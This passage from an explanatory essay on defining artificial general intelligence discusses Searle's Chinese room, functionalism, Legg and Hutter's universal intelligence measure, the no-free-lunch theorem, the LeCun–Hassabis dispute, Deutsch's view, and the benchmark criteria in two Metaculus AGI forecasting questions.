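According to the *systems reply*, the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese, so Searle thinks the system wouldn't either. Some defenders say that the man would now contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replies that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while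 the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another.

Searle's inference from the man to the system is weaker than he makes it sound. What is true of a system running inside something need not be true of the thing it runs in. For example, a simulated games console can crash while the laptop running it carries on normally. So the man's ignorance doesn't prove that nothing in him understands Chinese. Searle's complaint that his opponents beg the question is stronger. They can't argue that the system must understand because it gives the right answers, since whether right answers are enough is what he disputes.

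The *robot reply*, from Yale, proposes putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have some connection with actual hamburgers. Searle notes that this already concedes that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and is doing the same work as before. This answer again assumes that if the man doesn't understand, the robot doesn't either, so it is only as good as his answer to the systems reply.

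Searle holds that some machines can think, because people are machines and they think. In his view, understanding is a biological product, like milk, and a system needs the same causal powers as a brain to produce it. Martians might also be able to think, if their brains had those powers despite being made of different stuff, but only investigation could tell. He argues that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and he sees no reason to expect that simulating understanding would produce understanding. His opponents can answer that some simulations produce what they simulate, since a simulated adding machine really adds. Searle grants that adding machines calculate, but denies that they have any idea what a "4" means.

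The paper is mainly about whether symbols mean anything to the system that uses them. Philosophers call this property *intentionality*, the capacity of a belief or a desire to be about something. Searle also thinks that brains cause consciousness, but someone could accept his claim about meaning and leave open whether an intelligent machine would have experiences.

### Functionalism

*Functionalism*, a third position alongside Searle's and the behavioural definition, holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. For example, the belief that it is raining is a state that seeing drops on the window tends to cause and that, combined with a wish to stay dry, tends to make someone take an umbrella. Anything with states related to each other, to the senses and to behaviour in the right ways has that belief, whether it runs on neurons or silicon chips. *A Computational Foundation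 for the Study of Cognition* states a computational version of functionalism, in which the right kind of computational structure is enough for having a mind.

A functionalist can agree with Block about the lookup table. Suppose an interrogator mentions that his name is Pradeep. A person who hears this forms a memory that can combine with other beliefs and influence many later remarks. The table has a separate set of stored conversations for every possible name, and nothing in it seems to play the role of remembering one. McDermott could reply that the machine's place in the table carries the same information. But a functionalist has to settle this by looking at the machine's organisation, because its answers won't settle it.

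Functionalists hold that any system with the right organisation understands, and Searle disagrees. He imagines a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, and a man who carries it out by opening and closing valves on water pipes. Searle thinks it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese. A functionalist has to accept that they do if they reproduce the organisation that makes up understanding, however odd that sounds.

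The neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for theories of cognition help to classify these views. Roughly, a theory can describe what a system computes, the steps it follows, or the physical machinery that carries out those steps. A behavioural definition stays at the first level, functionalists generally work at the second, and Searle's causal powers belong to the third. Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, notes that Pylyshyn and others proposed similar schemes.

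Block also doubts functionalism. He imagines a body operated by a crowd of tiny people who copy the organisation of a human mind, and he thinks it may have no mind. Functionalists sometimes answer that a system's inner workings can't matter if they make no difference to anything it does or would do. The lookup table rules out that defence, because its inner workings do seem to matter. It doesn't refute functionalism, which doesn't depend on that defence.

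The harder problem for functionalists is how much detail to require. Requiring the full organisation of a human mind would exclude Block's Martians, but requiring only that inputs lead to suitable outputs would admit the lookup table. A textbook by David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, which McDermott discusses, uses the table to argue against what they call "input-output functionalism", which is effectively a behavioural view. A useful definition of general intelligence would need a level of detail between these two, which functionalism itself doesn't specify.

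### Three cases

The differences are easier to see if we apply each account to the same three cases: the lookup table, an alien that behaves as people do but has unfamiliar brain processes, and a person who fails every test because a drug has paralysed her. She can't speak, type or blink, but she can still follow what her doctors say.

| Account of intelligence | Lookup table | Alien | Paralysed person |
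|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the test | Yes | Yes, if it passes | No |
| Capacity to reply sensibly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong equivalence to humans | No | No | Yes |
| Block's psychologism | No | Yes | Yes |
| Functionalism | No, unless it preserves the right organisation | Depends on the detail required | Yes |
| Searle, on understanding | No | Depends on its brain's causal powers | Yes |

The strict test does worst on the paralysed person. She scores zero, and a definition based only on the score can't take the reason into account. A defender of behavioural definitions can switch to capacities, as Block suggests, and say that she would answer well if the drug wore off. But that requires knowing which conditions only stop her from answering and which would have removed the ability. If an illness had destroyed most of her memory and reasoning, she would also score zero, but the verdict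 should be different. Doctors can tell the cases apart because they know something about how the drug affects nerves and muscles, which is knowledge of what is happening inside her.

Block's position gives the answers most people would probably want in all three columns, but it does so by saying very little. He rules out one sort of processing, and says only that an intelligent system needs some kind of "richness" that his machine lacks. He suggests that this richness might involve applying general principles of problem-solving and learning, and admits that he wishes he could say more. He doesn't need a rival theory to make his refutation, but a definition of AGI would need one.

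### What someone would have to find out

The capacity definition covers how a system would respond to all inputs, including those nobody has tested. Even if a system matched human experts on every test anyone has thought of, its scores would cover only a sample of those inputs. A defender of the definition would still need reasons to think that the sample was fair and that the result would hold for other inputs.

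Someone who requires strong equivalence would check which steps the system takes and whether its timings and mistakes follow the human pattern, and would also need a good theory of how humans do the same tasks. An investigator following Block would check the mechanism for anything like stored replies that only repeat somebody else's thinking. A functionalist would have to find internal states that play the roles of beliefs and goals, perhaps by altering one and checking whether the others and the behaviour change as they should. Searle would need to know whether the hardware has the causal powers that produce understanding in brains. Nobody has identified those powers, so nobody can run this check today.

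A benchmark score records only outputs, so it can't directly show what happens inside a system, but it can still be evidence of it. Harnad (1991) points out in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, as Turing did in his reply to Jefferson, that in practice we all use some form of behavioural test on one another. Even Searle concedes that if a robot behaved enough like a person, it would be rational to attribute a mind to it until we learned how it worked. But he thinks we should withdraw that judgement if it turned out to run on a program.

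The same score is better evidence of understanding in a person than in a machine. When a student passes an oral exam, the examiner already knows that she has a human brain and learned her subject in roughly the usual way. That background rules out most of the strange ways she could have got the answers right. With a machine, someone has to establish the background separately, and experiments on how models reach their answers are one way to start.

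Looking inside a system also wouldn't be enough to show that its intelligence is general. A system could meet the criteria of Block, the functionalists and even Searle while understanding only restaurants. Its generality depends on how many kinds of thing it can think about, and finding that out means testing it on many different tasks.

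## What "general" and "human-level" leave open

Anyone who tests a system on many tasks has to choose the tasks and decide how well the system must do them. Definitions of AGI usually use the words "general" and "human-level" for these choices, and people who agree on both words can still disagree about whether a given machine is AGI.

### Which tasks, and whether to do them or learn them

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions by whether a system must be able to do tasks straight away or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. The tasks can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. That gives eight combinations, and people use "general" for all of them.

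The distinction between what a system can do and what it can learn affects how people judge current systems. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, said in May 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years earlier. According to the news site The Decoder, he added that they still lack the ability to learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer definitions based on learning, partly because a tester can time how fast a system adapts to a new task, whereas checking that it can do everything requires more and more benchmarks. Testing learning still requires someone to choose the new tasks.

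Definitions of AGI also leave open whether it must be able to do physical work. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has defined AGI as a system that can do pretty much any *cognitive* task humans can do. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that this seems to exclude tasks like walking. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak instead proposed a test that involves physical work, in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in a random kitchen. Finding the mugs in a stranger's kitchen also takes reasoning, so it isn't obvious whether making the coffee counts as a cognitive task.

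It is also unclear what counts as one system. A company could sell an assistant that passes each request to whichever of fifty specialised programs handles it best. The customer would see one system that does fifty things, but an engineer might count each program as a separate system.

### Which humans

"Human-level" could refer to the median adult, a well-educated adult, the expert in each field, or all humans together.

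The median adult is an odd standard because most adults can't do most specialised tasks. The median adult can't speak Finnish or fly a helicopter, so a machine that can't do either already matches the median. The standard is demanding only for things that nearly everyone does, such as following a conversation in a noisy room. The battery of tests by thirty-three authors uses a well-educated adult instead, who knows more, but what that adult knows depends on their education.

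No single person meets the standard of expert performance in every field. A machine that met it would have to match a tax lawyer at tax law, a chemist at chemistry, and so on through thousands of fields. The standard of all humans together is higher still, because it includes things that only large groups achieve, such as designing an airliner. Google DeepMind's scheme grades systems at several levels, so it doesn't have to choose a single standard.

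Imagine an office assistant that works entirely through a computer. It matches the median adult on all of a hundred desk tasks, such as summarising a report or planning a trip, and a well-educated adult on eighty of them. It relies on a separate program to read scanned documents, and it forgets what it learns during a job. If AGI means any product that can already do all hundred tasks as well as the median adult, whatever programs it combines, the assistant is AGI. Each row below changes only one part of that definition.

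| Question | Original answer | New answer | Why the assistant now fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks count? | A hundred desk tasks | Also settling a month-long quarrel between colleagues | It forgets what they told it last week |
| Must one system do them all? | No, programs can be combined | Yes, a single model | It can't read scans by itself |
| Do or learn? | Do the tasks now | Also learn a new job as fast as a new employee | It retains nothing |
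| Do physical tasks count? | No | Yes | It has no body |
| Which humans? | Median adult | Well-educated adult | It falls short on twenty tasks |

The assistant is the same in every row, so two people could agree on everything it can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoided most of these choices by including every task that a computer could pose and leaving humans out. They describe an agent that acts on an environment and receives an observation and a reward after each action. In their example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the money is the reward. The best strategy is always to guess one head if the coins are fair, but an intelligent player should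 notice if they are heavily biased and change strategy.

They define the universal intelligence of an agent as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
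- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed "reference" computer.
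- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's final score.

Kolmogorov complexity measures how much pattern something has. A very short program can print a trillion zeros, but for a typical random string of a trillion digits, no program is much shorter than the string itself.

There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter can't give them all equal weight. They give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 for the first four values of $k$, but then gives 58. IQ tests count 10 as the right answer, so they already reward using Occam's razor.

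Suppose there were only two environments. In one, the agent earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time, and the shortest program for this game takes 3 bits. The other is chess, whose shortest program takes 10 bits. (These lengths are invented, and real chess would need far more.) A chess specialist has an expected reward of 0.1 in the alternating game and 1 in chess. A simple learner has expected rewards of 0.8 and 0.2.

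$$\Upsilon(\text{specialist}) = \frac{0.1}{2^3} + \frac{1}{2^{10}} \approx 0.013$$

$$\Upsilon(\text{learner}) = \frac{0.8}{2^3} + \frac{0.2}{2^{10}} \approx 0.100$$

The learner scores more than seven times as high, despite being bad at chess. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well.

The weights also mean that any single complex environment barely affects the score. If chess took 1,000 bits to specify, perfect play would add only about $10^{-301}$, and presumably most jobs are at least that complex. Legg and Hutter admit that a human might not score very high compared with some machine-learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in handling information from human senses. A high score is therefore not the same as human-level ability, and the formula provides no pass mark for AGI.

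*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The scores also depend on the choice of reference computer. Suppose another computer has chess built in as a short command, so that chess takes 3 bits and the alternating game takes 10. The specialist then scores about 0.125 and the learner about 0.026, which reverses their order. Legg and Hutter expect such changes to matter little for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference computer is simple, but they concede that nobody has found an elegant solution.

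The definition is precise, but nobody can calculate the score. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, we would need to know what every shorter program produces, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do. The sum also covers infinitely many environments, but a test can use only a finite number. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents in a random sample of environments and replacing $K$ with a measure that also counts running time. Legg and Veness worked on this problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and acknowledged that building a practical test was not straightforward.

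Legg and Hutter see no need for the definition of intelligence to be a test. They compare it to the definition of randomness. If "random" meant passing a set of statistical tests, they argue, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. They would rather define the ideal and then look for better tests of it. This is the opposite of Bridgman's approach, though their definition is still purely behavioural. They say they don't care whether a high-scoring agent is a clever algorithm or a gigantic lookup table.

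### The no-free-lunch theorem

Critics have argued that the *no-free-lunch theorem* makes universal intelligence impossible. According to *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), the theorem's several versions share the conclusion that no algorithm performs better than any other when we average uniformly over all possible problems of a particular type. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) describes a version for yes-or-no questions, in which every learner averages exactly 50 per cent accuracy on cases it has not seen.

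For example, suppose a learner finds out that three of four mushrooms are poisonous. There are sixteen ways to label four mushrooms as poisonous or safe, and only two fit what the learner knows. The fourth mushroom is poisonous in one and safe in the other. If both are equally likely, "poisonous" and "safe" are equally good guesses. The same is true whatever the learner found out about the first three, so no method of guessing can beat a coin toss.

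The no free lunch theorem gives every possible labelling equal weight, so seeing three poisonous mushrooms gives us no evidence about whether a fourth is poisonous. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objects that this would make general learning futile, which contradicts our experience. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they don't weight environments equally. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor* shows that some algorithms do better than others on average if simpler problems get more weight. However, the algorithms with the best guarantees are computable only in the limit, so no real machine could run them exactly.

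The theorem shows that a learner needs some assumptions about which patterns are likely, but not that those assumptions have to be narrow. The assumption that simple patterns are more likely, for example, helps in chemistry, grammar and cooking. Finding out whether it suits the problems we actually face requires evidence about those problems, which the theorem doesn't provide.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, less technically, that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. This would settle the matter if every task needed separate effort, but what a system learns for one task often helps with another. Dhar and colleagues make this point with a result showing that learning several tasks together can give stronger guarantees about performance on new but related tasks.

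### LeCun and Hassabis

This argument became a public quarrel in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said. His example was chess, which humans play badly compared with machines because they can't remember and search enough moves.

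Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both human brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program. He also thought it amazing that humans had invented chess in the first place, along with science and the 747.

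Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues reply to Hassabis that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Both sides overstate their case. A general ability doesn't have to be the best at anything, so chess engines that beat humans don't show that human intelligence isn't general. A family car is more general than a racing car or a tractor, even though it loses to the first on a track and the second in a field. The "tiny sliver" argument is based on all possible problems, most of which have no pattern for anyone to find. Echolocation is better evidence that human abilities are limited, because some animals use it to find their way and humans can't match them.

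Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is too broad, because an ordinary laptop is also an approximate Turing machine and nobody thinks that makes it generally intelligent. He doesn't seem to think it is enough either. A month after describing foundation models as approximate Turing machines, he said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that current AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). The 747 is also a poor example for a claim about the brain, since it took thousands of people to build one.

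Much of the dispute is about terminology. In an earlier talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called human intelligence "quite specialized" and AGI "kind of a misnomer", which is much easier to defend than "complete BS". Goldfeder and colleagues accept that humans adapt extremely well within the range of tasks they evolved for, and Hassabis accepts that the range has practical limits. They still disagree about what to build, because Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to aim for specialised systems that exceed humans at important tasks.

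### Deutsch on explanation

The physicist David Deutsch gives a different reason for thinking that humans are general. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", meaning that a person could come to understand anything that any other being could explain, given enough time and aids such as writing and computers. He defines an explanation as an account of what exists and why it behaves as it does, so a system that only makes accurate predictions isn't explaining anything. On his account, an AGI would be a program that can create new explanations without limit, as people can.

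On this account, generality has no degrees. Deutsch compares it with the universality of computers. A slow computer with enough memory can run any program that a fast one can, so the fast one isn't more universal. People likewise differ in how much they know and how quickly they think, but he holds that no explanation is permanently out of anyone's reach. He therefore thinks that no system can be "sixty per cent of the way to AGI", and that a chess engine isn't a small piece of an AGI. LeCun's point about memory and search speed wouldn't trouble him, because he treats these as limits that people can overcome with better tools.

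Deutsch's argument is weakest in the step from computing to understanding. With enough paper, a person could carry out any computation by hand, but might understand it no better than the man in Searle's room understands Chinese. Deutsch needs a further argument that people can always understand an explanation, not just follow its steps. There might also be explanations that people could understand if shown them but would never come up with on their own.

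Deutsch's account is also hard to turn into a test, since no finite number of explanations can prove that a machine could create any possible explanation. He thinks the output can't show whether a machine is creative unless we can explain where that output came from, since the programmers may have supplied the ideas. His is therefore a process definition, and it has the same difficulty as the others, since he says nobody yet knows how the creative process works.

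### Definitions that no human meets

A common objection to definitions of AGI is that many of them would exclude every individual human. This is true of any definition that requires a system to do everything humans can do or to match the expert in every field. It is also true of Gubrud's, because nobody could do all the work in essentially any industrial or military operation. It isn't true of Deutsch's definition, which includes people by design, or of Legg and Hutter's, which has no pass mark.

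Changing "do" to "learn" helps only partly. A bright eighteen-year-old could perhaps learn *any* one job, such as dentist, translator or electrician, but she wouldn't live long enough to learn *every* job. This difference matters much less for software, because a company could make a thousand copies of a program and train each for a different job. Whether the program has then learned a thousand jobs depends on whether the copies count as one system.

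The objection is serious for anyone who says that AGI means a mind as general as a human one, because a definition that every human fails must have described human generality wrongly. It is much less serious for someone who wants to know when machines could replace a workforce. The owner of a mine doesn't care that no single miner can do every job there. But a machine's failure to do every job in the mine wouldn't show that it lacked general intelligence, since each of the miners would fail too.

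## Lists of named tests with pass marks

Forecasters have to settle on a definition of AGI because someone eventually has to decide whose forecast was right. Two long-running questions on the forecasting site Metaculus give some of the purest engineering definitions. Each question names four tests with pass marks and asks when a single system will pass all four.

### Two questions from 2020

Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* opened in January 2020. Its author admitted that AGI is hard to define precisely. He wanted a definition tied to established benchmarks, and he thought that this one set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than a separate question about machines matching humans. The system has to do four things:

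- *Loebner Silver Prize:* reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal in the Loebner contest, which the organisers reserved for a program that judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation.
- *Winograd test:* score at least 90 per cent on questions about what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it the suitcase.
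- *SAT mathematics:* reach the 75th percentile of that year's students (a score of 600 in 2016) on the mathematics section of the American college entrance exam. The system may use only images of the exam pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- *Montezuma's Revenge:* learn this 1984 Atari game from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

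The author described all four as easy for a typical college-educated person, though by definition three-quarters of students miss the SAT mark.

The four abilities must belong to one "unified" system. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or name the objects on the screen while it plays. This rules out a set of specialised programs sold as one product, like the office assistant that needed a separate program to read scans.

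By March 2023, when Our World in Data reposted the question as Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), the same four tests defined only "weakly general AI". The stronger term had gone to a second question, which opened in August 2020 and asks about the "first general AI system". A copy on the prediction market Manifold, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, preserves an older version of its criteria:

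- *Adversarial Turing test:* pass a two-hour test in which the participants can send text, images and audio, and the judges ask difficult questions in order to unmask the machine.
- *Model car:* assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. The testers may give the system a suitable robot body.
- *MMLU:* answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, ranging from law to virology, with at least 75 per cent right in every subject and 90 per cent on average.
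- *APPS:* write correct programs for at least 90 per cent of the "interview-level" problems in this coding benchmark. Only the first attempt counts, and the program must pass every check.

This list also requires a unified system, but its human baseline is much higher, because each test only has to be "completable by at least some humans" and no one person has to be able to complete them all. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced MMLU, estimates that specialists would score about 90 per cent if each answered the questions in their own field. The pass mark on that test is therefore close to the standard of an expert in every subject.

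A public demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from a system's developers can resolve either question. If people dispute a claim about the first list, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote on it. For the second list, a similar committee can also resolve the question by itself.

### Is only the Atari game left?

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who writes about AI, posted in February 2026 that the Atari game was the only test on the first list that AI had not yet passed. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with passing the Winograd test and GPT-4 with passing the SAT. However, the question requires a single system to pass all the tests. A newer model could presumably pass all three, but Mollick's individual claims also need checking.

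GPT-4.5's pass is based on the experiment in which judges picked it over a real person in 73 per cent of five-minute games. That is good evidence that it can pass a casual Turing test, but the Loebner version may be harder. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) rates it the hardest item on the list because it is the only adversarial one, in which judges try to make the system fail. Metaculus administrators have noted that judges in past contests asked the programs Winograd questions, which are harder than small talk. Whether GPT-4.5 met the criterion depends on how strictly one reads "of the type".

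Mollick's claim that GPT-3 met the Winograd criterion is wrong. In OpenAI's 2020 paper on the model, its best score was just under 90 per cent on the original questions and about 78 per cent on WinoGrande, the larger set that Metaculus gives as an example. Even GPT-4 scored only 87.5 per cent on WinoGrande, according to OpenAI's technical report. Today's models are far stronger, so they have very probably met this criterion.

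OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, at about the 89th percentile, which is comfortably above the pass mark. But its testers supplied images only for questions that needed them, whereas Metaculus requires the whole exam to be given as images of the pages. Current models can read a photographed exam, so someone could easily repeat the test under that rule. The limit of nine SAT exams in the training data is harder to satisfy, because a model trained on much of the public web has probably seen more, and outsiders can't count them. Some copies of the criteria omit this limit, so Metaculus may have dropped it, in which case the criterion is almost certainly met.

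Mollick was right that the Atari game remained. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player guides an explorer through an underground pyramid. The game is notoriously hard for programs that learn by trial and error, because pressing buttons at random almost never earns a point, so the program has no feedback to learn from.

Specialised programs can explore the whole first level, but they are slow. One of them, Go-Explore, remembers promising places in the game and returns to them before exploring further. *TopoExplore* (2026) reports that it reached the last of the 24 rooms in 62 per cent of runs, with a median of 42 million frames for the successful runs. At the game's 60 frames a second, that is about 194 hours of play, nearly twice the limit. The paper's own method also looks for unvisited rooms that the agent has surrounded. It found rooms faster early on, but was no quicker over the full level.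 Neither program would qualify even if it finished within the limit, because neither can explain an SAT problem.

General-purpose models have the opposite problem. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes trying games on Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a computer by looking at the screen. Operator struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours. The blogger thought the Metaculus question had been "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 showed broad ability with language and DeepMind's Agent57 showed it with Atari games. But those were two separate systems, and the unified clause excludes such combinations.

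Operator is an old system, and its failures are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 could do. Developers may have no reason to spend a hundred hours of game time on a forecasting question. The rule also doesn't specify how to treat a model that has read walkthroughs of the game, which could save it most of the exploration.

### The second list has further to go

Nobody seems to have published a test that meets the first criterion on the second list. The imitation tests described earlier used only text and lasted at most 100 minutes. The criterion is still less demanding than Barnett's imitation test, which also requires expert judges.

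There is no well-known demonstration of the model car either. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work. It let language models control a robotic arm, a real four-legged robot and several simulated bodies, using methods that ranged from commanding the motors directly to giving higher-level instructions. These experiments test whether a general model can perceive a scene and act in it, which is part of what the car requires. Building the car would also take hours of precise work with small parts, and one badly fitted part early on could spoil the rest of the build.

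MMLU is the only item on this list that models have clearly passed, at least in the version given in a March 2026 copy of Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. That version requires only an average of 90 per cent, and OpenAI reported about 92 per cent for its o1 model in 2024. The older version also required 75 per cent in every subject, and an average doesn't show whether a model met that requirement. A separate Metaculus question, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions* (2020), was still open in November 2025.

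The coding criterion is harder to judge because developers now tend to report newer coding benchmarks, so there is no prominent APPS score for the leading models. These models may well be able to reach 90 per cent on APPS, but a strong result on another coding test wouldn't satisfy the criterion as worded.

Both questions were still open in late July 2026.

### The last item sets the date

Both lists join their items with "and". If $T_1$ to $T_4$ are the dates on which a system first passes each test, the earliest possible date for the whole list is

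$$T = \max(T_1, T_2, T_3, T_4)$$

If AI passes the four tests in 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2028, the definition dates AGI to 2028, and would do so even if the first three passes had come ten years earlier. The requirement that a single unified system pass all four can delay the date further, because different systems might have passed the tests.

Requiring a system to pass every test on a list makes it harder for a narrow system to qualify, since a chess engine or a chatbot might do brilliantly on one test. But each extra test is also another way the date could depend on something peripheral. Forecasters who agree about every test can still disagree about the whole list, because the chance of passing them all depends on how the results are related. Suppose each of four tests has a 90 per cent chance of being passed by the end of 2027. The chance that all four are passed is about 66 per cent ($0.9^4$)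 if the results are independent, 90 per cent if the tests would be either all passed or all failed, and 60 per cent if at most one would be failed.

This also explains why progress on one test may hardly affect the forecast. If forecasters already expect the Atari game to be the last test passed, a pass on the SAT gives them no reason to change the date unless it changes when they expect a system to pass the Atari test.

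The community median for weakly general AI, the date that forecasters think is as likely to be too early as too late, has moved both earlier and later. When a Manifold user opened *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the median was October 2025. An undated copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, from before July 2025, shows a later median, in the autumn of 2027. By 18 July 2025 the Metaculus median was 2 May 2027, and by the end of August it was 19 April 2027. It then moved later. In late 2025 it was 17 October 2027, on 20 June 2026 it was 23 June 2028, and by 26 July 2026 it was 23 August 2028.

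Between the end of August 2025 and 20 June 2026, a period of less than ten months, the median moved fourteen months later. The passage of time could account for nearly ten of those fourteen months, because a forecaster who always thinks the event is twenty months away has to move the date a month later every month.

Forecasters might have concluded that no developer would bother with the game, begun to read the Loebner criterion more strictly, or become less optimistic about AI in general. The people who returned to update their forecasts might also have differed from those who didn't. The total number of people who had ever made a forecast rose only from 1,674 to about 1,700. Metaculus lets users suggest factors that could affect the date, but the suggestions don't show which explanation is right. Two of the most popular in late 2025 were a Chinese war over Taiwan, with 27 votes, and an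 AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna, with 22.

A smaller question makes the Atari explanation less certain. In August 2025, the 61 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) gave a median date of February 2026 for an AI that could learn the game in under thirty minutes. That sounds much harder than learning it in a hundred hours, yet the median date for the whole list was more than a year later. The two groups may have disagreed about the game, or the larger group may have expected something else, such as the unified clause, to cause the delay.

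The second question's median has been steadier. On Metaculus it was July 2032 in August 2025, September 2032 in March 2026, February 2033 in June 2026 and October 2032 by late July. Its forecasters disagree widely, though. In June 2026 they gave a one-in-four chance of a date before 20 March 2029 and the same chance of one after June 2041.

### How criteria go out of date

These definitions depend on tests that other people wrote and maintain. The Loebner Prize last ran in 2019, the year before Metaculus adopted the prize's silver medal as a standard, and no program ever won that medal. *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened on Metaculus two years after the last contest. The phrase "of the type that would win" keeps the criterion usable without the contest, but anyone judging a claim has to work out what the organisers would have accepted.

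The MMLU criterion seems to have changed in a more important way. Manifold's copy has the older wording:

> at least 75% accuracy in every task and 90% mean accuracy across all tasks

The March 2026 copy of the Metaculus question keeps the 90 per cent average but has no minimum for individual subjects, so strong results elsewhere can make up for a serious gap in one subject. A system that scored 93 per cent in fifty-six subjects and 50 per cent in the last would average just over 92 per cent. It would fail the older version and pass the newer one.

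There is a practical case for removing it. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions it checked. If the answer key is wrong often enough, a system that knows virology perfectly could score below 75 per cent. Whatever Metaculus's reason was, people who forecast before and after the change were predicting slightly different events under the same title. Manifold says its version will follow the Metaculus criteria, so its users may now be betting on a rule that differs from the one shown on the page.

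An organisation that keeps a flawed criterion may end up waiting for a meaningless event, but changing the criterion weakens the main advantage of a fixed definition, which is that nobody can adjust the pass mark after seeing the results. A dated record of each change would at least let people see which definition a forecast used.

### A cup of coffee or a day's work

Steve Wozniak's coffee test uses one task that needs many abilities instead of a list of tests. To make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, a machine has to find everything and cope if there are no clean mugs. Dennett's quick test of a great city uses the same idea.

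The coffee test works only if nobody prepares a robot specifically for it. A company could train a robot to make coffee in ten thousand kitchens, and it might then succeed in almost any kitchen but be unable to make toast. Wozniak's version also has no pass mark. To judge the result, somebody would have to specify how many kitchens the robot must try, how long it has and whether it may ask where the mugs are. With those rules, the coffee test would be an ordinary benchmark with one item.

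In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in which AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could perform acceptably. He favoured general systems that people could teach as they teach a new employee, rather than a separate program for each job.

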